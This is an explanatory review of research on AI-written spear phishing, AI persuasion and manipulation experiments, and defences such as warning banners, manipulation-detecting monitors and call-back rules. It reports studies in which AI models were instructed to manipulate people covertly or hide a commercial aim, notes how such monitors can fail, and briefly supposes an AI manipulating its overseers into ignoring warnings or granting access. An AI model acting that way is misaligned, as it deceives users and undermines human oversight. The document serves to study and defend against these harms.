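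In the Instagram study, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had several AI models, including GPT-4, write about 18,000 emails based on the accounts they had analysed, but sent none of them. Participants in a user study rated the AI emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database, and better on all eight qualities the researchers measured. The real emails were neither personalised nor written by the same models, so we can't tell whether the advantage came from the personal details or from the writing. Each AI email named between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and similar entities, but only one or two details came from the target's own posts. The AI had invented most of the rest, which a real recipient might have noticed.

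These findings don't help much with predicting which individuals will comply. In *Engineered Persuasion*, age, gender, past exposure to phishing and confidence in spotting it had no significant association with people's ratings, whether they said they would click, or how much the added detail affected them. That fits the weak results for the same characteristics in studies of human-written email.

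### Whether AI writes better phishing than people

Results from four experiments seem to conflict, but each used a different kind of human writer:

| Experiment | AI model and release year | Human writer | AI | Human | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 (2023) | Researchers following detailed rules | 30–44% | 69–79% | Clicked |
| Francia and colleagues, text messages | GPT-4 (2023) | Students with little time | 28% | 21% | Said they would click |
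| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Experts, one email for everyone | 54% | 54% | Clicked |
| Czybik and colleagues | Phi-4 (2024) and other small models | An expert, one email per person | 10% | 24% | Clicked |

The earliest of these, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), sent emails about Starbucks to 112 volunteers. Everyone in a group got the same email, so the study tested the writing and not personalisation to individuals. An ordinary phishing email had a click rate of 19% to 28%. GPT-4's email did better than that, but much worse than one the researchers wrote using a published set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant. When GPT-4 also used those rules, the click rate was between 43% and 81%, a range too wide to rank its email against the researchers' version.

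In the two Heiding experiments, AI was far behind human experts in 2023 and level with them a year later. The AI probably improved, but the researchers also changed the story used in the emails and gave the AI much more information about each person. The human email's click rate fell from at least 69% to 54%, which accounts for part of the apparent catching up.

In the pilot study *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), 25 participants each ranked 12 text messages written for them and marked the point above which they would intend to click. They all knew the messages were deceptive, so nobody was fooled. The study appeared in a journal in August 2026. In September, news outlets including KSL (*AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, 2026) and the Daily Herald (*Raising the alarm*, 2026)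 cited its figures as showing that AI messages had fooled people 28% of the time and human ones 21%.

The paper is much more cautious than the headlines. It calls the difference uncertain and stresses that the human writers were novices working under time pressure. The reports also said that AI matched or outperformed humans 80% of the time, but that figure counts ties in the AI's favour. Messages about the participant's job worked better than those about hobbies or social media posts. That finding is perhaps more useful for forecasting than the comparison between AI and human writers.

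KSL also reported that a message mentioning a co-worker is 2.3 times as likely to get a click as one from a generic organisation. The figure appears to be an odds ratio of 2.29 from *Engineered Persuasion* for the most personal emails compared with the least personal. The corresponding shares were 43.0% and 31.9%, again of people who said they would click.

In the one experiment where an expert wrote individual emails to real inboxes, AI clearly did worse. The results of comparisons with a single expert email or with rushed students are too imprecise to show which did better. All these comparisons used models from 2023 or 2024, or small ones from early 2025, and much stronger models have followed. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their local models had, so repeating their experiment with a leading model would probably narrow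 the gap. They treat the human writer's 24% as an upper bound on what such models could achieve, but there is no good reason to expect AI to stop there, because someone who spends seven minutes on each email isn't close to the limit of what is possible.

### Three cents an email

AI's advantage is much clearer in cost and speed. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on searches and computing to produce 4,010 personalised emails, or about three cents each. Each email took about 45 seconds on a single graphics card, while the human took seven minutes. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email with commercial models. Doing the same research and writing by hand took them 34 minutes per recipient.

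At Braunschweig's click rates, each click cost about 30 cents with the AI's emails and took 29 minutes of work with the human's. Even at $2.25 an hour, the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, those 29 minutes would cost $1.09. The AI needed 50 hours for its 4,010 emails, which would have got about 400 clicks. In that time, the human could have written about 430 emails and got around 105 clicks. A second graphics card would have halved the AI's time.

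Even cheap emails may not be profitable, because most clicks earn a criminal nothing. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack brings in $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one. They took these percentages from online marketing because they had no such data for phishing. With their middle value of 2.35%, an attacker would have to email 9,878 people to recover the $16,120 cost of building the system. But that number depends on the 54% click rate among their volunteers. If only 10% click, as at Braunschweig, the same formula gives about 70,000 people. That is a lot for one employer, but not for a criminal group that attacks many employers.

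Personalising an email is also worthwhile only if it earns the attacker more than a generic email, which costs almost nothing. The study's rates imply that a generic email to all 7,741 staff at Braunschweig would get about 326 clicks. Personalising it for the 4,010 people with public information would raise the total to about 512. That is an increase of a little over half across the whole staff, compared with the headline result of nearly three times as many clicks. The extra 186 clicks would cost about 65 cents each. By Heiding and colleagues' middle estimate, a click is worth about $3.20 on average, so an attacker who already has the system would profit from personalising the email to everyone with a public page, including people a human attacker would not have spent seven minutes on.

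## When the AI converses and adapts

In a conversation, a scammer can find out why the other person hesitates and respond to that, which a single email doesn't allow, however well personalised it is. Researchers can't let an AI system defraud people to test how well this works, so in most experiments the AI has argued about politics, asked for donations or recommended products. These experiments measure AI's persuasiveness well, but using their results to predict who would fall for a scam takes several further steps.

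### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with humans or with AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

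| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and looked at what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

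When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and people rated its arguments as weaker. AI's lead over experts therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver.

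The AI might lose that lead in a scam, because a caller can't deliver 294 words in a second and a long message full of facts would look odd coming from a supposed colleague. But even the slowed AI matched coached debating champions, whom few criminals can hire.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the canvassers' own effect was barely distinguishable from zero, so this ratio is imprecise. In a follow-up survey months later, the effects on opinions had shrunk substantially and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading would matter more to a political campaign than to a scammer, who may need only one payment.

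### Who was moved

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 listener characteristics changed the AI's advantage over humans, and only two clearly did. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those relatively favourable, who also had less room to increase their support. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

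The other 12 characteristics could still predict who is persuaded by AI, even though they weren't found to moderate its advantage over human persuaders. Suppose a human persuader moves Grace by 2 points and Hassan by 12, and an AI moves Grace by 8 and Hassan by 18. The AI's advantage is 6 points for both, so whatever makes Hassan different from Grace wouldn't count as a moderator of that advantage, even though the AI moves him more than twice as far.

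If AI's advantage were about the same for everyone, the old predictors would carry over well, because the people most easily persuaded by humans would also be the most easily persuaded by AI. The experiments give some support to the idea that the advantage is similar across people. It was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. But subgroup averages can hide large differences between individuals, and the experiments tested arguments about policy, not scams.

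The clearest evidence about who was moved at all concerns people's starting position. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. Someone who started at 45 out of 100 needed only a small shift to count as a supporter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which had 76,977 participants, some of whom took part more than once. The AI conversations moved participants by an average of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among those who disagreed at first.

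A scam has no exact equivalent of a prior opinion. The closest may be whether the target was already expecting the request, which NIST's researchers found to matter for email. If so, the best predictor would be what the target happens to be expecting that week, which an employer rarely knows in advance.

### Opinions and actions

An attacker needs the target to act, and changing the target's mind may not be the way to achieve that. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, much as a phishing victim does, though this website was genuine. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

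The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. These are too few data points to rule out a moderate correlation. A direct comparison in the first experiment is more convincing. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition (0.20 against 0.07 standardised units) but barely changed its effect on signing (12 against 13 percentage points).

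These correlations compare methods of persuasion, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. A further analysis suggests that often they weren't, because the AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition but raised signing mainly among people who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues call the second effect mobilisation, meaning that the AI got people to act on a view they already held.

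If scams work the same way, a test of how easily someone's opinions change would pick out the wrong people. Those at risk would be people already inclined to do what the scammer asks, such as a customer who has been worrying about her bank account or an assistant who prides himself on paying invoices quickly. This is only an analogy, but it is consistent with the email studies, in which how well the story fit the reader's circumstances mattered more than any personality trait.

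### Manipulation in finance, politics and health

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, covering finance, public policy and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They had an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, chat with people while secretly steering them towards a particular investment fund, policy position or food supplement. In one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same hidden aim but told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of chatting.

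The table compares the cards with the AI instructed to manipulate. "Changed sides" counts only people who initially opposed the view being promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 65% | 3.4 (2.6–4.5) |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 62% | 1.5 (1.3–1.8) |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 49% | 2.1 (1.6–2.7) |
| Policy: donated from a bonus | 12% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
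| Health: changed sides | 46% | 55% | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) |
| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The AI's effect was largest in finance, but in every domain it changed what people thought more than what they did with their money. The effect on spending was clearly more than chance only in finance. The sums were at most a few dollars.

The results don't show that people are safer from manipulation about their health than about their savings. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds on their own than the cards in the other domains, so the AI had less to add. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training limited what it would say. A model without those limits might change more minds.

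Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, for example, Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action, even though fewer became more convinced of their initial view. But these comparisons combine the AI groups with the control group. They show that the national samples behaved differently, including when participants only read cards, but not that AI had a stronger or weaker effect in one country. Still, a compliance rate measured among employees in the UK may not apply to those in India.

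The researchers also used a second AI model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The AI with instructions to manipulate used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the AI with only a hidden aim. Yet the two were about equally successful. The AI with instructions got 49% of opponents to change sides and 14.7% of people to donate, compared with 46% and 14.6% for the AI with only a hidden aim. The instructions did help in some other comparisons, such as health, where 55% of opponents changed sides with them and 41% without.

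Conversations were less likely to end in agreement when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on outside sources. The AI may have resorted to fear and guilt with people who were already resisting, so these tactics didn't necessarily make agreement less likely. The counts are also imprecise, because the second model agreed with human raters on only 57% of the difficult cases. Still, counting manipulative phrases seems a poor way to predict whether a conversation will end in agreement, much as urgency and authority failed to predict clicks on the emails that Tóth and colleagues sent.

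*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 616 people, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the AI which side to take in some conversations but never told it to persuade. People's opinions shifted towards the side it took. The AI flattered or deferred to nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with whether they changed their minds.

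### A shopping assistant with a hidden aim

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
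|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI chat, AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with AI told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Chatting with an AI made little difference to participants' choices until the researchers told it to persuade. The labels then reduced its success, but the reduction could be due to chance. When the AI hid its aim, its success fell by about a third, but it was still far more successful than the search engine, and participants rarely noticed.

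The AI seems to have succeeded partly by making the other books less appealing. People chose a sponsored book more often when the AI attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Most of the praise it gave the sponsored books was not clearly associated with people choosing them.

These participants had come to choose a book, and a sponsored one cost them nothing extra. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, roughly two-thirds took the dollar, whichever way they had shopped. The 61% therefore measures how easily AI can redirect a choice someone is already making and doesn't care much about. A scammer usually has to get people to do something they hadn't planned to do, so success rates would probably be lower. The closest match among scams would be a fraud that diverts an existing intention, such as a false invoice for work a company really ordered.

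### What a personal profile adds

Whether AI persuades better when it has information about the person is disputed. *The levers of political persuasion* contains the largest test. In some conversations, the AI models had the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also details such as age, education and party. This information increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points, from 8.5 points without it. No single method of personalisation added more than one point.

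Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that AI tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In the bookshop experiment, participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI had described such books in personal terms. But the AI chose when to do this, and talkative, interested participants may have given it more information to use. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had an AI assistant argue against expert recommendations in everyday decisions. They conclude that people are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even when the assistant uses no personal information.

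The results may conflict partly because personal information serves different purposes. In a debate about pensions, a good argument works on most people, so choosing a different one for each person adds little. In a phishing email, a personal detail helps make the sender believable. At Braunschweig, AI personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8 in the fairest comparison available, a far larger relative gain than the 5% in the political experiments.

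The political experiments also measured something narrower than adaptation, because even without a profile, the AI could read what participants wrote and reply to it. Comparing a conversation with a fixed 200-word message by the same model is a better guide to the value of adapting. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Some of that gain must come from people spending longer with the AI and reading more, so it is best treated as a rough upper limit on what adapting to the person contributed.

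### From an open argument to a scam

An argument about policy can succeed without deceiving anyone. In *The levers of political persuasion*, automated checks rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate, and participants could weigh them up. A scam depends on a false belief about who is asking or why, and skill at presenting facts may not help much with that. The researchers told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. But inventing a statistic about immigration is very different from pretending to be someone's bank. The investment and bookshop experiments are closer to scams because the AI hid its aim, although it was still openly an AI.

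The actions in these experiments were also much safer than those a scammer wants. The students whom Harris and colleagues phoned gave up harmless details far more readily than sensitive ones. So a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of people who sign a petition doesn't imply the same rise in the share who reveal a password. An odds ratio might transfer a little better, since it allows for a lower starting rate, but nobody has tested this.

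Attention is probably the largest difference between these studies and the workplace. Researchers paid participants to have the conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. Employees can delete a message, and most do. If an AI could deceive 30% of the people who talked to it for ten minutes, but only one in ten employees talked to it that long, it would deceive 3% of the staff. Who was deceived would then depend heavily on who replied to strangers. But a busy employee who does reply may check less carefully than a participant with nothing else to do.

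The direction of the effects probably carries over best. There is good reason to expect an AI that can answer questions to deceive more people than the same AI sending one message, at least among those who reply. There is much less reason to expect any particular success rate, or that the people who changed their minds about pensions would be the ones to approve a false invoice.

In all of these experiments, researchers also gave the AI its goal. An AI system with aims of its own might manipulate the people who oversee it, for example by persuading an engineer to ignore a warning or grant it more access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger as a reason for studying persuasion, but they didn't test it, and there is little evidence on it. Phishing records are unlikely to fill the gap, because overseeing an AI system is unlike receiving an unexpected email from a stranger. An overseer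 may work with the same system every day, has good reasons to trust most of what it reports, and may be the only person checking a particular decision.

### What adaptation does to a ranking

An invented example shows how an employer could still use a ranking of its staff. Suppose Erin complies with 5% of ordinary phishing emails and Farouk with 20%. Suppose also that an AI then personalises the emails, which multiplies each person's odds of complying by 2.74, the odds ratio in the headline comparison at Braunschweig. Erin's odds rise from 0.053 (5/95) to 0.144, a probability of about 13%. Farouk's rise from 0.25 (20/80) to 0.685, or about 41%.

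Now suppose the attacker makes eight independent attempts. Erin's probability of resisting all eight is 0.87 to the eighth power, or 0.34, so the attacker has about a 66% chance of catching her at least once. For Farouk, the chance is about 98%.

| Attack | Erin | Farouk | Farouk's risk relative to Erin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary email | 5% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| One personalised email | 13% | 41% | 3.2 times |
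| Eight ordinary emails | 34% | 83% | 2.5 times |
| Eight personalised emails | 66% | 98% | 1.5 times |

Farouk remains the more susceptible in every row. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number, or making the same number of independent attempts on each person, can't change their order, so a ranking based on old simulations would be as accurate as before.

The ranking would be much less useful, though. If a company had 900 people like Erin and 100 like Farouk, and correctly identified and protected everyone in the second group, it would save 20 of the 65 people expected to fall for one ordinary email, or 31%. With eight personalised emails, it would save 98 of about 692, or 14%. Protecting 100 people at random would save 10% on average. Nearly 600 of the people ranked as low-risk would still fall for at least one of the eight emails.

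The odds ratio of 2.74 probably overstates what personalisation adds. The fairer comparison gives about 1.9, at which eight attempts would have about a 53% chance of catching Erin and about a 95% chance of catching Farouk, so the conclusion hardly changes. Repeated attempts are also not fully independent. Some people become suspicious after the first one, and a colleague's report may stop the rest. But an attacker who learns from each failure could make later attempts more successful.

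A ranking of people by susceptibility is only reliable if personalisation helps the attacker equally with everyone. Choosing the right story for each person made Ann and Ben equally susceptible in the earlier example, and it can even reverse a ranking. Suppose an attacker has ten possible stories. Farouk falls for each of them 20% of the time. Erin falls for nine of them only 1% of the time, but for the tenth, about her daughter's school, 41% of the time. Her average is 5%, so a simulation that picks stories at random will correctly rank her as much safer than Farouk. But an attacker who knows which story suits each person will fool Erin 41% of the time and Farouk only 20%.

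Trying many stories isn't enough to make Erin easier to catch than Farouk. An attacker who sent eight of the ten stories in random order would catch Erin about 38% of the time and Farouk 83%. The attacker has to learn enough about Erin to choose a story likely to work on her, either by researching her in advance or by drawing her into a conversation.

How often this would happen depends on how differently people respond to the same story. *The levers of political persuasion* similarly argues that personalising arguments can only help if different messages work on different people, and it takes the small gain it found from personalisation as a sign that these differences are small. That suggests rankings would mostly stay the same in political persuasion. Responses to phishing stories probably vary more, since a message about a school is believable only to someone with a child there. At Hydari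 and colleagues' university, a click also predicted the next one better when the two emails used similar cues. Researchers could test how well rankings hold by sending the same employees a series of fixed emails, then letting an AI choose a story for each person and checking whether it caught the same people.

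## Which defences depend on spotting the deception

An employee who follows a link to a fake login page may stop because she notices that the page is fake, sees a warning, or remembers a rule against logging in from a link. If she logs in with a key that works only on the real site, her account is safe even if she notices nothing. An attacker gains less by writing fluently, researching her job and trying again when the defence relies less on her judgment.

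| What the person has to do | Example | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a fake | Check an email for mistakes | Write a better fake |
| Stop when prompted | Heed a warning banner | Explain the warning away |
| Follow a fixed rule | Call a supplier back on a known number | Ask for an exception |
| Nothing | Use a login key tied to the real site | Get the account reset without the key |

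### Recognising a fake

Security advice has long been to look for spelling mistakes, generic greetings and odd phrasing. That was reasonable when many phishing emails had poor grammar or made little sense, as Heiding and colleagues noted in 2023. Language models correct such mistakes at almost no cost and can put each recipient's name in the greeting. The advice could do harm if people take a well-written email as a sign that the sender is genuine.

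The choice of cue may never have mattered much. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 employees suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking.

People also seem to overlook one of the more useful cues, the sender's address. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, sent one of 12 phishing emails to each of 7,044 accounts at a German university hospital. About 26% of recipients tried to log in on the fake page. An address that appeared to belong to the hospital raised this rate by only 0.2 percentage points over an outside address, a difference chance could easily explain. The rate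 was 4.9 points higher for plain-text emails than for formatted ones, so a phishing email doesn't need to look polished to work.

An attacker eventually has to ask for something valuable, such as a password, a code or a payment to a new account, however well the message is written. So it still makes sense to check whether the address is right, whether this sender would normally make this request, and where the money or password will go. The mindfulness training by Jensen and colleagues, which reduced compliance with a single email, comes closest to testing this advice.

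An attacker can get past these checks too. Someone who has taken over a colleague's account writes from the right address. Someone who chats with an employee for weeks can make an unusual request seem normal, or can ask for something routine, such as logging in to read a shared document.

### Alerts in a conversation with an AI

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alerts help people resist an AI assistant that is steering them. In the study, 150 US adults used GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user, claiming to have human memories or describing one option much more warmly than another. After each tactic, the participant made a choice, and the researchers recorded whether it was the one the AI favoured.

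A separate AI model monitored the conversation for these tactics. In two of the five groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever the monitor detected one, and a message named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider. Each group had 30 people, randomly assigned:

| Group | Followed the AI's steer | p-value against no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 0.073 |
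| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.147 |

The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons. Only the dismissible alerts clearly reduced compliance, by 18 percentage points. When the AI praised a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative, half of the people who had no help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible alerts. Requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit over letting people dismiss the alert. The groups are too small to show that alerts work better than a briefing.

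The alerts didn't make people more aware of manipulation. When asked afterwards to rate how present such tactics had been on a scale from 1 to 7, people with dismissible alerts gave an average of 3.1 and those without help gave 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. This is less surprising in the alert groups, where people had little reason to flag a message that had already triggered an alert.

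Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. But the barking may simply have made people wary of whatever the AI had just suggested. The compliance rate counts only choices that followed a scripted tactic, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected good suggestions. The monitor gave each person in the dismissible-alert group about 13 alerts, and about four came when the script contained no manipulation.

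People who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow its steer (a correlation of 0.22, or about 5% of the variation). People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages, but they followed the steer about as often as everyone else (a correlation of −0.07). The researchers measured both characteristics after the conversations, so following the steer may have increased people's trust in AI.

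Nobody had to stay in the hotel or pay for it. GPT-4o didn't respond to the alerts, but an adaptive attacker could truthfully tell the user that the monitor often makes mistakes.

Alerts had a larger effect in an experiment that avoided the problem of detection. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Belief in the view the AI was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 among people without alerts, and by 3.3 points, or 78% less, among those who saw alerts labelling its manipulative replies.

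The labels came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which a real attacker wouldn't share. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model detect the tactics from the text, but its agreement with two human annotators was only 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The 78% is therefore closer to what a perfect detector might achieve than to what people can expect from one today. Everyone who saw the labels also had to read a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the notice may have produced part of the effect.

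### Warnings on emails

Warnings work very well in workplace experiments. At the company in *Phishing in Organizations*, the short warning that reduced clicking also cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998. A longer warning that gave reasons for the suspicion cut them to 893, but the difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant.

Tolsdorf and colleagues compared 11 measures at the German hospital four months after their first test. They sent an email about a cafeteria voucher to groups of 587 staff. Of those without any protection, 16.5% tried to log in on the fake page.

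| Measure | Reduction in login attempts |
|---|---|
| Warning banner, with the sender's name replaced by "untrustworthy" | 94% |
| Email moved to the spam folder | 90% |
| Coloured warning banner | 83% |
| Plain-text warning banner | 80% |
| Link disabled, so that people had to copy the address | 61% |
| "External" tag in three places | 58% |
| "External" banner | 53% |
| Warning page in the browser after a click | 44% |
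| "External" tag beside the sender's name | 24% |
| Sender's display name hidden | 18% |
| "External" tag in the subject line | 17% |

The last three reductions could be due to chance. Many employers use "external" tags because the tags need no phishing detector, but without one, they also appear on every legitimate email from outside. A banner that marks a particular email as dangerous is much more informative.

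Neither experiment measured what happens when such banners appear on legitimate emails. The company put its warnings only on the simulated phishing, so employees could have learned that a banner meant a test. Tolsdorf and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because false alarms would make people trust the banners less. Zhuo and colleagues cite evidence that general warnings lose their effect after a few repetitions, and that varying their appearance only delays this.

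Better phishing could increase false alarms. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 emails are phishing. A filter puts warning banners on 90 of these and on 99 (1%) of the 9,900 legitimate emails, so about half the banners are correct. Then attackers start using AI to write a different, plausible email for each person, and the filter catches only 50. The employer makes the filter stricter until it catches 90 again, but it now also flags 495 (5%) of the legitimate emails, so only 15% of the banners are correct. Employees who keep seeing banners on legitimate emails will probably start to ignore them.

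Even the best banner may not stop a persistent attacker who needs only one account. In the first hospital test, the chance that a recipient would try to log in within 12 hours was about 6.5%. At that rate, 69 emails give a 99% chance of at least one login attempt. A banner that prevented 94% of attempts would reduce that chance to about 24%, but an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would raise it to 98%. These calculations assume that people respond independently and nobody removes the emails.

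### Warnings during calls and payments

When someone receives a warning during a scam call, the caller can try to counter it. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scammer who poses as a prosecutor and answers a fraud alert with legal threats and forged court documents.

Kim and colleagues played such a call to 98 people, after telling them that the caller might be a real prosecutor or a scammer. One group got no warnings, one got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and one got an AI system's prediction of the scammer's next move at every stage. At the request for financial information, the groups' average suspicion scores were 5.2, 6.0 and 6.3. By the final stage, they were 4.4, 5.6 and 5.7. Kim and colleagues present this as a success for the repeated predictions, but suspicion was almost as high with the single warning at these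 two stages. They didn't measure whether anyone would have complied.

False alarms are a problem here too. In the same study, a model trained on Korean scam calls wrongly flagged about 2% of legitimate conversations, while a 2025 version of ChatGPT flagged about 20%. The legitimate conversations were about police summonses, so they were unusually easy to mistake for scams. But if five in every 1,000 calls from unknown numbers were scams, even a 2% error rate would produce about four false alarms for every real scam.

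A warning also has to come before the victim pays. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict, after each turn of a call, whether it is heading towards the theft of information or money. Its 5,645 Chinese-language calls are synthetic, so the results don't show how well the models would work with a live caller who changes approach.

A phone or bank can also issue a warning without judging the conversation. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking to a number that isn't in their contacts. They have to wait 30 seconds before continuing, and can end the call with one tap. The caller's choice of words can't prevent this warning, because it depends only on what the phone is doing. But the caller can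 keep talking during the pause, or have the victim use another device.

Google reports that the UK pilot helped thousands of users end calls. Google gives no rate or comparison group, so we can't tell how many people continued after the warning, or how many would have hung up anyway.

Banks face a similar problem in measuring their warnings. NAB (2024), an Australian bank, reports that customers abandoned more than $100 million in payments in the 15 months after it introduced alerts for unusual transfers. Some of those payments may have been legitimate, and some customers may have paid the scammer another way. NAB points out in *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* that it can't see a criminal's messages or calls, and learns of a scam only when the customer tries to pay. By then, the scammer may have told the customer to expect an alert and ignore it.

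The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests showing warnings mainly on higher-risk transfers. That would reduce false alarms, but an attacker who learned which transfers trigger a warning could ask for smaller ones.

### Rules that ignore the story

Under a fixed rule, people handle a type of request the same way however convincing it seems. Suppose a supplier emails an accounts clerk to say that its bank details have changed. A call-back rule requires the clerk to phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records before changing anything. Even if an attacker wrote a perfect email, they take no part in that call. A number given in the email could connect the clerk to the attacker instead.

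None of the experiments described so far tested call-backs, two-person approval or help-desk checks, so the case for them here rests on how they work. There is some evidence on simpler rules. In the ViKing role-play, telling the secretaries not to give confidential information to unknown callers helped, but more than half still disclosed it. GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* reports more encouraging results from real life. Mobile-money users who had practised handling scams by phone lost 20% less money to fraud six to nine months later, and the proportion who shared their phone, SIM or PIN information fell from 19.7% to 17.6%.

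Two-person approval requires a second employee to authorise a payment. If each of two people would wrongly approve a false invoice 20% of the time, and they decide independently, both will approve it only 4% of the time. But if the second person trusts the first and signs 80% of what she has approved, both will approve it 16% of the time. The second check protects the company much better if the second person contacts the supplier instead of reading the same email. An attacker who knows about the rule can also write to both employees.

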